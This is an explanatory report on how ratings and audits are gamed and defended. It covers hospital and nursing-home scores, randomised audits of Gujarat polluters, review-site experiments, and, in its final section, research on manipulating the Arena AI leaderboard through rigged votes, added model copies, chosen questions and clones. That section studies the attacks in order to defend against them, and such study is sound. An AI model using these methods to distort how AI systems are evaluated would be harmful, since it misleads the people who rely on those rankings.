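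Comparing England with the rest of the United Kingdom helps estimate how much of the improvement was real, since Scotland and Wales had similar health services but no star ratings. Carol Propper and colleagues found that the targets cut the share of English patients waiting more than six months by several percentage points relative to Scotland. Bevan and Richard Hamblin found that England met the eight-minute ambulance target, while the other countries missed it by large margins. The waiting-list result is more convincing, because the ambulance comparison uses the same doctored records. Some of England's lead also came from rapid increases in government health spending.

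### Nursing homes that graded themselves

The United States has rated its nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. State inspectors supply one part of the rating, and the homes themselves initially reported the other two, staffing and quality of care, to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. In 2014 *The New York Times* looked at more than 50 homes on a federal watch list for poor care and found that nearly two-thirds had four or five stars for staffing and quality.

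CMS grades inspections on a curve within each state, so only the best 10% of homes can get five stars for inspections. The self-reported scores had no similar limit. Xu Han, Niam Yaraghi and Ram Gopal studied Californian homes and found that profits rose with the star rating, which gave owners a reason to exaggerate. They also found that some owners appeared to do so.

Staffing was easy to exaggerate because nursing homes reported it for only two weeks a year, around the time of an inspection. In 2018, CMS switched to daily payroll records that its auditors can check. Kaiser Health News compared the two sets of figures and found that seven in ten homes had fewer staff than they had claimed, with an average shortfall of 12%. CMS immediately gave nearly 1,400 homes one star for staffing because they had gone too many days without a registered nurse or couldn't prove otherwise.

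A home that brought in more staff for the inspection could have reported those two weeks honestly and still misled everyone about the other fifty, so the 12% doesn't directly measure lying. Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski found in the payroll data that staffing rose around inspections and fell afterwards. Registered nurses' hours were also 42% lower at weekends. Collecting data every day removed the benefit of raising staffing for only two weeks, and CMS later added weekend staffing and staff turnover to the rating.

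Nursing home quality scores still depend heavily on what homes report about their own residents. Prachi Sanghavi and colleagues checked one of these scores by comparing the homes' reports with hospital bills for residents seriously injured in falls. The homes had reported only 57.5% of about 150,000 such falls between 2011 and 2015.

Reporting had barely improved a decade later, when the US health department's inspector general repeated the exercise. It announced in September 2025 that homes had failed to report 43% of such falls. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report them, so a family choosing a home for its low rate may have been choosing one that left falls unreported. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the homes that gained most from gaming had the best scores, and the rating for falls was close to uninformative at the top.

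CMS has begun to correct another self-reported measure, the share of long-term nursing home residents who take antipsychotic drugs. In 2025 it said it would add insurance claims to the homes' own reports, which would raise the national figure from about 14.6% to 17%. The increase would come from counting existing prescriptions that the homes' reports had missed, not from greater drug use.

Payroll data matter more now that other federal pressure on staffing has eased. In 2024, CMS set a national minimum of 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. Federal courts struck down the main requirements in 2025, Congress blocked enforcement until 2034, and CMS repealed the standard that December. Homes can now fall below 3.48 hours without breaking a federal rule, but their star ratings still reflect the shortfall.

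### Hospitals that refuse to answer

A nursing home that submits no payroll data gets one star for staffing. This is reasonable, because homes have to submit the data to be paid by Medicare. The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit founded by employers in 2000, similarly tried to penalize hospitals that didn't answer its voluntary survey, and lost in court.

Leapfrog gives about 2,800 hospitals a safety grade from A to F twice a year, using up to 22 measures. Half the grade is based on outcomes such as infections, and half on practices such as hand hygiene. Medicare supplies much of the data, and Leapfrog's own survey supplies the rest. When a hospital didn't answer the survey, Leapfrog had to fill in the missing values.

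Until 2024, when a hospital did not report, Leapfrog used its latest score if there was a recent one. Otherwise, for three of the four practices in dispute, it used the average of similar hospitals, which favored below-average hospitals. If the average for hand hygiene was 90 out of 100, a hospital that would have scored 60 gained 30 points by not reporting. In fall 2024, Leapfrog began giving hospitals that did not report the lowest category, worth 15 points for hand hygiene, unless they had a score from the previous two rounds. The hospital that would have scored 60 would now lose 45 points by not reporting, but one that would have scored 95 would lose 80, so the penalty is largest for the hospitals that would have scored highest.

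Five Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare had stopped answering Leapfrog's survey during the pandemic. In spring 2024 they had three Cs and two Ds. Under the new rule the Cs became Fs, and the hospitals sued. In March, Judge Donald Middlebrooks of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) ruled that their grades were unfair and deceptive and ordered Leapfrog to withdraw them.

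The numbers in the ruling are awkward for Leapfrog. Hospitals that did not answer its survey got 60 points out of 400 on the four disputed practices. Hospitals that answered averaged 362, and none of them got the lowest category on all four. The five Florida hospitals had scored 370 when they last took part, in 2021. For hospitals that did not answer, Leapfrog also dropped three other survey measures and spread their weight over the remaining measures, which raised the weight of the four low scores from 24% of the grade to 31%.

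Leapfrog argued in its defence that hospitals stay silent because they have something to hide. In theory, if answering takes no effort, the best hospitals will answer, then the next best will answer to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and so on, until only the worst are silent. But Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, testified that the survey takes two weeks of staff time, so a good hospital might also decline. The Leapfrog Group's *How Safe is Your Hospital?* (2024) had said the change was based on the actual performance of hospitals with missing data and on expert advice. Middlebrooks found that nobody had analysed whether silent hospitals performed worse on the disputed practices, and that the expert panel had never voted on the change.

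Internal messages suggested another motive. Binder had written that giving the lowest score would be "a major incentive to report to the survey". Leapfrog also sells its data to insurers and others, for between $7,500 and about $250,000 in 2022, and according to a document produced at the trial, fuller participation would help to defend those prices. The incentive seems to have worked, as participation rose from 73% to 79% after the change. It had been 64% in 2023. Middlebrooks found no evidence that the penalty had made patients safer.

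The trial didn't settle whether the five hospitals deserved poor grades. Leapfrog's expert removed the four disputed scores, spread their weight over the remaining data, and found that the grades stayed just as poor. The hospitals' expert filled the gaps with average scores and got better grades. Binder (2026) maintained in *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* that the disputed scores were unlikely to have changed the result. The hospitals' Cs and Ds before the penalty, when Leapfrog filled most of the gaps generously, suggest that they were middling to weak. An F signaled worse quality to patients, but the lower grade was based on an unanswered form.

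Patients seem to have believed the grades. At West Boca, one of the hospitals, walk-in emergency visits fell by about 15% from 2024 to 2025, while ambulance arrivals fell by only 3%. Ambulance patients mostly don't choose their hospital, so they are a sensible control group, but the figures come from the hospital's own chief executive. Only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' grade pages opened the document that explained the scoring.

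### What happened when Leapfrog stopped grading silence

The order covered five hospitals, but Leapfrog stopped grading all 450 that had skipped both its 2024 and 2025 surveys. Leapfrog says in *Frequently Asked Questions About The Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade* (2026) that it doesn't apply different rules to individual hospitals. The number of Ds fell from 224 to 55, and Fs from 22 to five, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores*.

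Assuming the other hospitals' grades stayed the same, about 40% of the 450 previously had a D or an F, compared with about 2.5% of the hospitals still on the list. Some of that difference came from the penalty and some may have reflected how safe the hospitals were, but the published grades don't show how much came from each. If some of it was real, patients can no longer see which of the ungraded hospitals are dangerous.

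Going ungraded also suits a hospital that expects a bad grade. The consultant Martin Nowak warned in Healthcare Brew (2026) that more hospitals might drop out now that not responding carries no penalty. No increase is visible yet. Leapfrog left 447 hospitals ungraded in November, three fewer than in spring, according to *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026). But a hospital lost its grade only if it had skipped both the 2025 and 2026 surveys. One that answered in 2025 and quit after the ruling would still have been graded in November, so the first clear evidence should come in 2027.

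Leapfrog is appealing the ruling for the South Florida hospitals, and its last brief is due on 18 December 2026. It argues that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment (Mayer, 2026, *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades*). An Illinois court accepted a free-speech defence of the grades in 2018. Florida's attorney general has separately sued Leapfrog and Binder, alleging that they misled consumers by giving the lowest scores without supporting data (Gay, 2026, *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*).

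Any rater that relies on a voluntary questionnaire, including those that grade AI companies, has to decide how to score a blank answer. Leapfrog has an option that most of these raters lack, because Medicare also has data on the hospitals that don't respond. It could grade every hospital using only Medicare's data and show the survey results beside the grade, with "declined to report" where there are none. The grade would leave out things patients care about, such as whether a hospital's computers catch dangerous prescriptions. But refusing to answer the survey wouldn't change a hospital's grade, and the court's order seems to allow this method, since the method would treat hospitals the same whether or not they respond.

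## Randomised experiments on reviewers and auditors

Leapfrog penalised all non-responding hospitals at the same time, and survey participation was already rising, so nobody can be sure that the penalty caused the further rise. If Leapfrog had randomly chosen which of these hospitals got the lowest scores, the two groups would have been alike on average in everything else, including unmeasured factors. Any later difference between them, beyond what chance produces, would have come from the penalty.

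Random assignment would also have settled the main doubt about Amazon's purge of March 2020, which is that most of the control products started their campaigns just as the pandemic began. But whoever runs a rating has to agree to treat people differently at random, so most experiments are short and cover only part of a market. Laboratory experiments are easier to arrange, but a volunteer with a few dollars at stake may not behave like a seller whose business depends on its star rating.

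### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The experiment closest to the rating of companies took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants there have needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as a borrower pays a credit rating agency. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

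An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But auditors and plants said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

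Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and drew lots. For two years, 240 plants kept the old arrangement and 233 had a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
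- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These repeats are called back-checks. The colleges weren't allowed to audit plants of this kind, so they weren't competing for the work.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

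Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't expect it. The table shows the results for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and for all pollutants together.

| | Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, by auditors | The same, by back-checks | Gap between auditors' and back-checks' pass rates, all pollutants |
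|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% | 29 points |
| New system | 39% | 14% | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors passed 93% of plants on particles, while 59% of the back-check readings were over the limit. As with the English ambulance times, the auditors' readings clustered just within the limit. The back-check readings show no such cluster, so they don't fit the innocent explanations that plants clean up only as much as the law requires or that the regulator set the limit at a level most plants already met.

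The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. The regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from the old reports about which plants were dirty, and could not identify some of the clean ones either.

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. When Duflo and colleagues subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's, the effect within firms was somewhat smaller and could be due to chance, though that comparison used fewer readings.

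### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the overall effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had bad records.

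The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants appear to have made most of the cuts in pollution. This matches the regulator's penalties. It ordered closure or cut off utilities, or threatened to, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An accurate report changed a plant's behaviour only if a bad result was likely to bring a penalty. The researchers roughly estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

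The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. The best clue is that reported pollution at those plants fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy. This comparison relies on timing rather than random assignment, so something else that changed that month could have caused the jump. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently had one at a plant under the old system became more accurate at other such plants.

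The data can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would keep winning clients despite the back-checks. If nobody checked, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. The reasoning is convincing, but anyone who adopts only one part can't count on the results of the whole package.

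### When cheating pays

Let G be what an auditor gains from a false report, p the chance that a back-check exposes it and leads to punishment, and F the auditor's loss from the punishment. Cheating is worthwhile only if G > pF.

Suppose a scorecard rates nine companies, and an evaluator would earn an extra $300,000 from a client for a false report in its favour. The evaluator expects $1 million in future profit from each client, and loses all its clients if the scorecard's publisher expels it. The first row shows an evaluator with six of the nine companies as clients, and the other rows show an evaluator with one.

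| Clients | What the publisher does | p | F | pF | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Checks two of nine reports | 22% | $6 million | $1.33 million | No |
| One | Checks two of nine reports | 22% | $1 million | $222,000 | Yes |
| One | Checks three of nine | 33% | $1 million | $333,000 | No |
| One | Checks three, but a check exposes only half of false reports | 17% | $1 million | $167,000 | Yes |
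| One | Checks all nine, and a check exposes half | 50% | $1 million | $500,000 | No |
| One | The same, but expels only half of those it exposes | 25% | $1 million | $250,000 | Yes |

A small pool of evaluators makes it practical to check every report, which would be a huge job for Gujarat's regulator, with about 20,000 plants to oversee. But a small pool also weakens the threat of expulsion. If only three evaluators are qualified, expelling one leaves a third of the work undone, and all three know that the publisher would hesitate to do it.

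A smaller penalty that the publisher would certainly impose may deter more than expulsion. Gujarat's pay for accuracy imposed such a penalty without requiring anyone to lose a licence. Dropping from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter cost an auditor 17,500 rupees per audit. At about six audits per firm under the new system, the loss came to roughly 105,000 rupees a year.

### How one early vote affects later ones

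Unlike auditors, volunteers who rate things online usually have no clients to please, but other people's ratings can sway them. This influence is hard to measure from ordinary data, because a comment with many early votes may attract more simply because it is good.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down (*Social influence bias*, 2013). They gave some new comments one artificial up-vote or down-vote, chosen at random, and left others alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. An artificial up-vote made a positive vote 32% more likely and raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. An artificial down-vote had no such lasting effect, because other users voted to correct it.

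The up-vote worked partly by changing opinions and partly by getting more people to vote on a site where most votes were positive. The effect varied with the topic and with whether voters were reading something written by a friend or an enemy.

If shoppers behave similarly, a fake five-star review distorts a product's rating by more than its own score, because it makes some later honest reviews more generous. Deleting the fake after 53 days, the median on Amazon, would leave those reviews in place. The down-vote result is less useful for predicting what happens after a review bomb, because users who correct one unfair vote may not correct 5,000, and people who arrive angry aren't trying to correct unfair votes.

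The remedy is to hide the running score from each person until they have rated. For a panel of experts, this means collecting every member's marks before anyone sees a colleague's. It adds no expense and works the same way for seven graders as for millions of raters.

### Airbnb's hidden and paid reviews

Hiding reviews also makes revenge harder. On the home-rental site Airbnb, guests and hosts review each other, and until 2014 each review appeared as soon as its author posted it. A guest could soften a complaint for fear of what the host would write back. In a randomised experiment, Airbnb hid each review until both people had written one or a time limit had passed.

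*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports an experiment in which Airbnb hid guests' and hosts' reviews of each other until both had submitted one or the deadline had passed. Guests' one-star ratings of hosts fell by 31%, because guests no longer had a bad review to retaliate against. Guests included negative text in their reviews 12% more often, and hosts 17% more often. The average guest rating fell by only 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star. People also reviewed more, apparently because they were curious to see what the other person had written. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports that the franker reviews didn't make it easier to avoid bad hosts and guests.

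In an earlier laboratory test of the same rule, hiding reviews cut the share of top ratings by 7.7 points and made people review less often. On Airbnb, the share of five-star ratings fell by only about 1.6 points and people reviewed more often, as Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues (2015) reported in an early draft, *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews*. One reason for the small effect may be that few guests had criticism to withhold. When Airbnb asked guests anonymously, 97% of those who left a review said they would recommend the place.

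Airbnb also tested whether paying for reviews would help new listings. The experiment ran from 2014 to 2016 and covered about 655,000 listings that had no reviews and whose guest hadn't written one within eight or nine days. For a random half of the listings, the guest got a reminder offering a $25 coupon for leaving a review of any kind. The other guests got only the reminder. Unlike the Amazon refunds, the coupon didn't depend on giving five stars.

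*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) reports an Airbnb experiment in which a coupon for leaving a review raised the share of guests who left one from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. So guests who wouldn't otherwise leave a review tend to have had slightly worse stays. Listings in the coupon group got about 1% more bookings, but for shorter stays, so the number of nights sold didn't change and revenue didn't measurably rise. Complaints stayed level. Later guests at these listings used Airbnb a little less afterwards, which suggests that they were less happy with their stays.

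The extra reviews achieved so little for several reasons. Most listings soon got other reviews. Airbnb showed a star average only after three ratings, and rounded it to the nearest half star. A rating that is 0.07 stars lower moves a three-review average by about 0.02, which the rounding usually hides. The paid reviews were also less accurate than their lower average suggests, because paid reviewers had had worse stays than unpaid reviewers who gave the same number of stars.

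Both researchers had worked for Airbnb and held a financial stake in it, and the company had the right to review the paper before publication. But the finding is hardly favourable to Airbnb, since they estimate the company spent around $250,000 on a programme that didn't work.

### Showing readers the fakes

Most websites quietly delete suspected fake reviews, but Yelp moves them to a separate page that anyone can read. In *A Tangled Web*, Ananthakrishnan, Li and Smith compared the two policies in 2014 with a mock restaurant site filled with real data. They recruited 554 online workers to choose a restaurant and promised a bonus of ten times the basic pay to anyone whose choice matched one of a hidden panel's top three.

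Workers who could see the suspected fakes through a link at the bottom of the page looked at 5.6 restaurants on average, compared with 4.6 for workers on the site that deleted them. They also chose restaurants with fewer fakes, 12.5 for every 100 honest reviews compared with 14.4. Differences that large would arise by chance about 7% and 8% of the time, respectively, so the evidence is weak. Workers browsed less when the fakes were marked and mixed in with the honest reviews than when they were on a separate page.

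In a second experiment, 109 workers saw four versions of the site and divided $4 among the versions according to how much they trusted each one.

| Version of the site | Average bet |
|---|---|
| Deletes fakes silently | $0.56 |
| Links to the fakes | $0.65 |
| Deletes fakes, but gives each restaurant a score based on how many it had | $1.28 |
| Links to the fakes and gives the score | $1.51 |

The score raised trust far more than the link did. Most workers never opened the linked page of fake reviews, but they trusted a site a little more when it had the link. The researchers called the number a "Review Quality Score", and a label like that might win trust even if the number meant nothing. The bets measured trust, which a dishonest site could also earn with a made-up score. The 2020 journal version of *A Tangled Web* adds that readers don't make good use of what fake reviews say, which is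 another reason to give them a summary.

Warning readers about fake reviews can protect them. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, had 10,000 people in the UK shop on an imitation of Amazon, where one of five equally priced products was worse than the others. Fake reviews led more people to choose the worse product and cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent. A short lesson on spotting fakes cut that loss by 44%. But warnings can go too far if they make readers distrust reviews in general. In a laboratory market run by Louis, Markopoulos and colleagues, buyers and sellers who lacked confidence in reviews traded less, and the quality of what they traded fell. A warning is more useful if it says which ratings are doubtful, so that readers can still trust the rest.

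### Few companies, few evaluators and private evidence

Gujarat's back-checks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument ten days later. A second evaluator of an AI developer needs the developer's permission to see its unreleased models and internal test results. The developer may also update a model between the two visits, so it would have to keep a copy of the version the first evaluator tested. A scorecard can't force a developer to grant access or keep that copy, but it can give marks for a safety claim only if the developer lets somebody else repeat the test, and list the other claims as unchecked. This avoids Leapfrog's mistake of treating silence as a bad result.

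Random assignment is harder with few evaluators. If only three firms are qualified, two may lack the skills for a particular company or may have worked for it before. Learning how a company's systems work also takes time, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields. They note that an auditor in a concentrated market has more reputation to protect, but that reports in very concentrated markets in the United States haven't stayed reliable without oversight, as happened with the big rating agencies before 2008.

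Nine companies are too few to repeat the Gujarat experiment. If five stayed under the old system and four moved to the new one, with one reading each and false passes as common as in Gujarat, the old group would average about 1.4 false passes and the new group 0.2. Chance could easily produce that difference.

A scorecard could randomise which claims it checks instead of which companies. If each of nine companies made 30 testable claims, back-checking a random 20% would mean repeating 54 tests. That is enough to estimate how often claims fail overall, but six per company is too few to rank the companies. The publisher should draw the claims only after the companies have submitted their answers, so that nobody knows in advance which ones to prepare.

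## Simulated attacks on AI model leaderboards

Nobody can back-check a vote on Arena the way engineers back-checked chimney readings in Gujarat, because a vote records which of two answers someone preferred, and another person may honestly prefer the other. To find out how far dishonest votes could distort the ranking, researchers have rebuilt Arena offline from its published votes and attacked the copy.

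### How votes become scores

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two models' scores into the chance that one beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

If A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A's chance of winning is therefore 1/1.56, or about 64%. Only the gap matters, so 1,200 points against 1,100 would also give 64%.

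Arena uses the formula in reverse, searching for the scores that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. With those scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

Arena's top models are rated so closely that a small increase in one model's rating can move it past several others. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, by Chris Hays and colleagues, reports that in early 2026 the first-placed model had a 58% chance of beating the 20th. That is a gap of 56 points on Arena's rating scale, or about three points per place.

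A dishonest voter can raise a model's rank without voting on it. Suppose each pair of models among A, B and C has met 100 times. B beats A by 52 to 48, A beats C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 58 to 42. Because every pair has met equally often, ranking by Bradley–Terry score is the same as ranking by total wins, so B comes first with 110 wins to A's 108. If dishonest voters turn three of B's wins over C into losses, B falls to 107 wins and A takes first place, although none of A's own results have changed.

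### What rigged votes achieve and cost

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack on a copy of Arena containing about 1.7 million real votes. The researchers had warned Arena's developers in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. Their simulated attacker voted only when it recognised the model it wanted to move. Models write so distinctively that simple software could identify most of them more than 95% of the time. The table shows how much it took to raise a model's ranking.

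| Move | Rigged votes | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker asked roughly 60 questions for every vote, because the target model seldom came up. If the leaderboard had no defences, the attack would have cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the software that recognises models.

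*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can waste fewer questions by voting in every contest, including the about 99% that don't involve their chosen model. In tests on the same 1.7 million votes, hundreds of rigged votes could raise a model's rank. In one run of about 27,000 new votes, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places with rigging and one place without it.

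Both teams assumed that the attacker could usually tell which models had written the answers, but attackers may be right less than 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues chose questions that bring out the differences between models. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Eve Fleisig and colleagues tried to identify models from their answers to ordinary questions from Arena users. They guessed correctly more than 80% of the time for most models with downloadable weights, but only 40% to 50% of the time for three OpenAI models, where random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

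In 2024, Arena already blocked suspected bots, limited how fast one visitor could act, and discarded votes on answers that gave away a model's name. While working with Huang and colleagues, it began adding logins and a test that visitors are human. Such measures make an attack more expensive but not impossible. If Arena refused repeated questions, for example, an attacker would pay an estimated $2.20 for each new one, or about $99,000 for the 45,000 needed to move the second-placed model to first. That would deter a hobbyist, but a large developer could easily afford it. Developers are also better than outsiders at recognising their own models' answers.

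The site can also look for accounts that vote unlike everyone else. In the simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random when their favourite wasn't involved, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. Publishing slightly altered scores would expose the second group, because their votes would follow the altered ranking. But the more the site altered the scores, the less useful the ranking became to honest readers. As of January 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard.

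Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched for the smallest set of votes on which a ranking depends. In 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, reversing three votes was enough to change the leader. No attacker could do this, because it requires choosing with hindsight among votes that other people cast. But it shows that the top two models were so close that a reader could reasonably have treated them as tied. A stricter test, which counted a change of order only if the two margins of error no longer overlapped, took about 13 times as many changes on average across seven datasets, including basketball and tennis results.

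### Why millions of votes are not enough

Arena's text board had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, more than five times as many as the copies that these researchers attacked. But the effect of a rigged vote depends mainly on how many votes that model has, and Gemini 4 Carbon led the board with only 4,262. By the Bradley–Terry formula, one extra win or loss against an equal opponent moves the score of a model with that many votes by about 0.08 points. If Arena had no defences, fewer than 100 rigged losses would have erased Gemini's seven-point lead.

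Huang and colleagues point out that new models are also more likely than others to come up in a contest, so an attacker targeting one would waste fewer questions. The ranking is therefore easiest to distort just after a release, when journalists are most likely to report it.

Models with long voting records are safer from vote rigging. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of rigged votes needed grows in proportion to the number of votes on the board. Moving a model up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 rigged votes on a board of about 100,000, which would scale to as many as 185,000 on today's text board. But they tested only boards between a quarter and twice the size of their own, and Min and colleagues needed just hundreds of votes on a board 17 times as large. How close the models' scores are probably matters as much as the total number of votes.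 In both *Leaderboard Hacking* and Hays and colleagues' simulations, the easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of similar scores.

Some of Arena's specialised boards are much smaller. Fleisig and colleagues say the code and web search boards have roughly as many votes as their own data, so their results apply to these boards without scaling.

### Extra models and chosen questions

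An attacker can also change a model's ranking without casting a dishonest vote. Fleisig and colleagues tested two such methods alongside vote rigging, using about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They limited the attacker to 10,000 votes or questions and ten added copies of a model.

| Attack | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Rigged votes, with each vote's effect on the ranking calculated | 20 places |
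| Rigged votes, following a simple rule | 15 places |
| Adding copies of another model | 15 places |
| Asking only questions that suit the favoured model | 15 places |
| Added copies and chosen questions together | 45 places |

To see how adding copies works, suppose that model A wins 45% of its contests against model B. A third model, C, loses to A 70% of the time and to B 55% of the time. With only A and B on the leaderboard, B leads. Adding C puts A ahead, with an average win rate of 57.5% to B's 55%. Ten copies of C would widen A's lead to almost 13 percentage points. In the simulation, the model in 19th place rose to fourth this way, although most models gained between one and seven places.

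Adding copies of C helps A only because real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Under the formula, if B is slightly better than A, B should also do slightly better against C. If people voted that way, more copies of C would leave A and B in the same order, apart from luck. But real models have different strengths, so A can do better than B against C even if B is slightly better than A.

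An attacker can also exploit this unevenness by choosing which questions to ask. One model climbed from 33rd to 18th when the simulated attacker added contests in Hungarian. Every vote in such an attack could be sincere, so a search for dishonest voters would not detect it. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight, but the site's operators would have to guess which grouping an attacker would use. When the researchers grouped questions by traits such as creativity or mathematics instead of language, models still gained up to 14 places.

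The figures for added copies and chosen questions are probably too high, because Fleisig and colleagues simulated new contests by duplicating old ones, which also copied any luck in the old results. They picked each model's best language from those with at least 20 contests, and a model can do well in 20 contests by chance. The models that gained most tended to have few contests in their best language, as one would expect if part of the gain were luck. Real questions in Hungarian would bring new votes, and some of the advantage would disappear. The 45-place rise combines both methods and warrants the most caution. Only nine models gained more than ten places from the combination.

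Removing a model can also reorder the others. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the 57,477 Arena votes, along with the 6% of contests it appeared in, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. A site that retires old models can unintentionally change the ranking of those that remain.

Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by strong models, an idea borrowed from elections. The Pacific island states of Kiribati and Nauru have both used voting systems that award points by ballot position. In Kiribati the points fall by equal steps, while in Nauru a first place is worth one point, a second place half a point and a third place a third. Political scientists have documented tactical voting and tactical nominations in both countries, but the tactics seem much less effective in Nauru. On the Arena data, a partial version of Nauru's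 rule cut the largest gain from adding copies of a model from 15 places to eight. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the rule mainly limits extreme cases.

### Clones and the best of many tries

A developer can benefit from entering a clone, a copy of its own model presented as a separate one, even when every vote follows the rating formula, because the clone gives it another chance to score well by luck. Copies of another company's model help the developer only if voters' preferences are uneven.

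Suppose a developer enters two clones of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the typical size of its chance error. The gap between the two scores will average 11.3 points. Their midpoint is on average the model's true score, and the higher score is half the gap above it, so the higher score overstates the model by 5.6 points on average. For N clones, the chance that every score falls below a given value is the chance for one score raised to the power N, from which the average highest score can be calculated. The last column assumes a gap of three points between adjacent places, as among the top 20 models in early 2026.

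| Equal entries | Average excess of the best score | Approximate places gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 points | 2 |
| 10 | 15.4 points | 5 |
| 27 | 20.0 points | 7 |

Meta had 27 private variants on Arena before Llama 4. Going from 10 entries to 27 produces a smaller gain than going from two to 10. The gains also shrink as votes accumulate. A published margin of ten points either way, like Gemini 4 Carbon's, means a standard error of about five points, which halves all the point figures.

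Testing many variants can raise a developer's best score by finding a better model as well as by luck. If the 27 variants differed in quality, with a spread as large as the chance error, the best score would be about 28 points above the average variant's, and roughly half of that gap would reflect a real difference in quality.

A clone gives its owner an extra chance of coming first, which Hays and colleagues call a "lottery ticket" effect. The clone's contests against other models also shift all the scores a little, which may help or hurt its owner, but the researchers prove that this second effect becomes small when there are enough models and votes. As an extreme example, if ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters 27 copies, its chance rises to 27 in 36, or 75%.

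Another simulation used Arena's boards as they stood on 1 January 2026 and treated the published scores as the truth. On the boards for coding, expert questions and long conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models, some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. Gains on the main text board were much smaller, and the very best and worst models gained almost nothing on any board.

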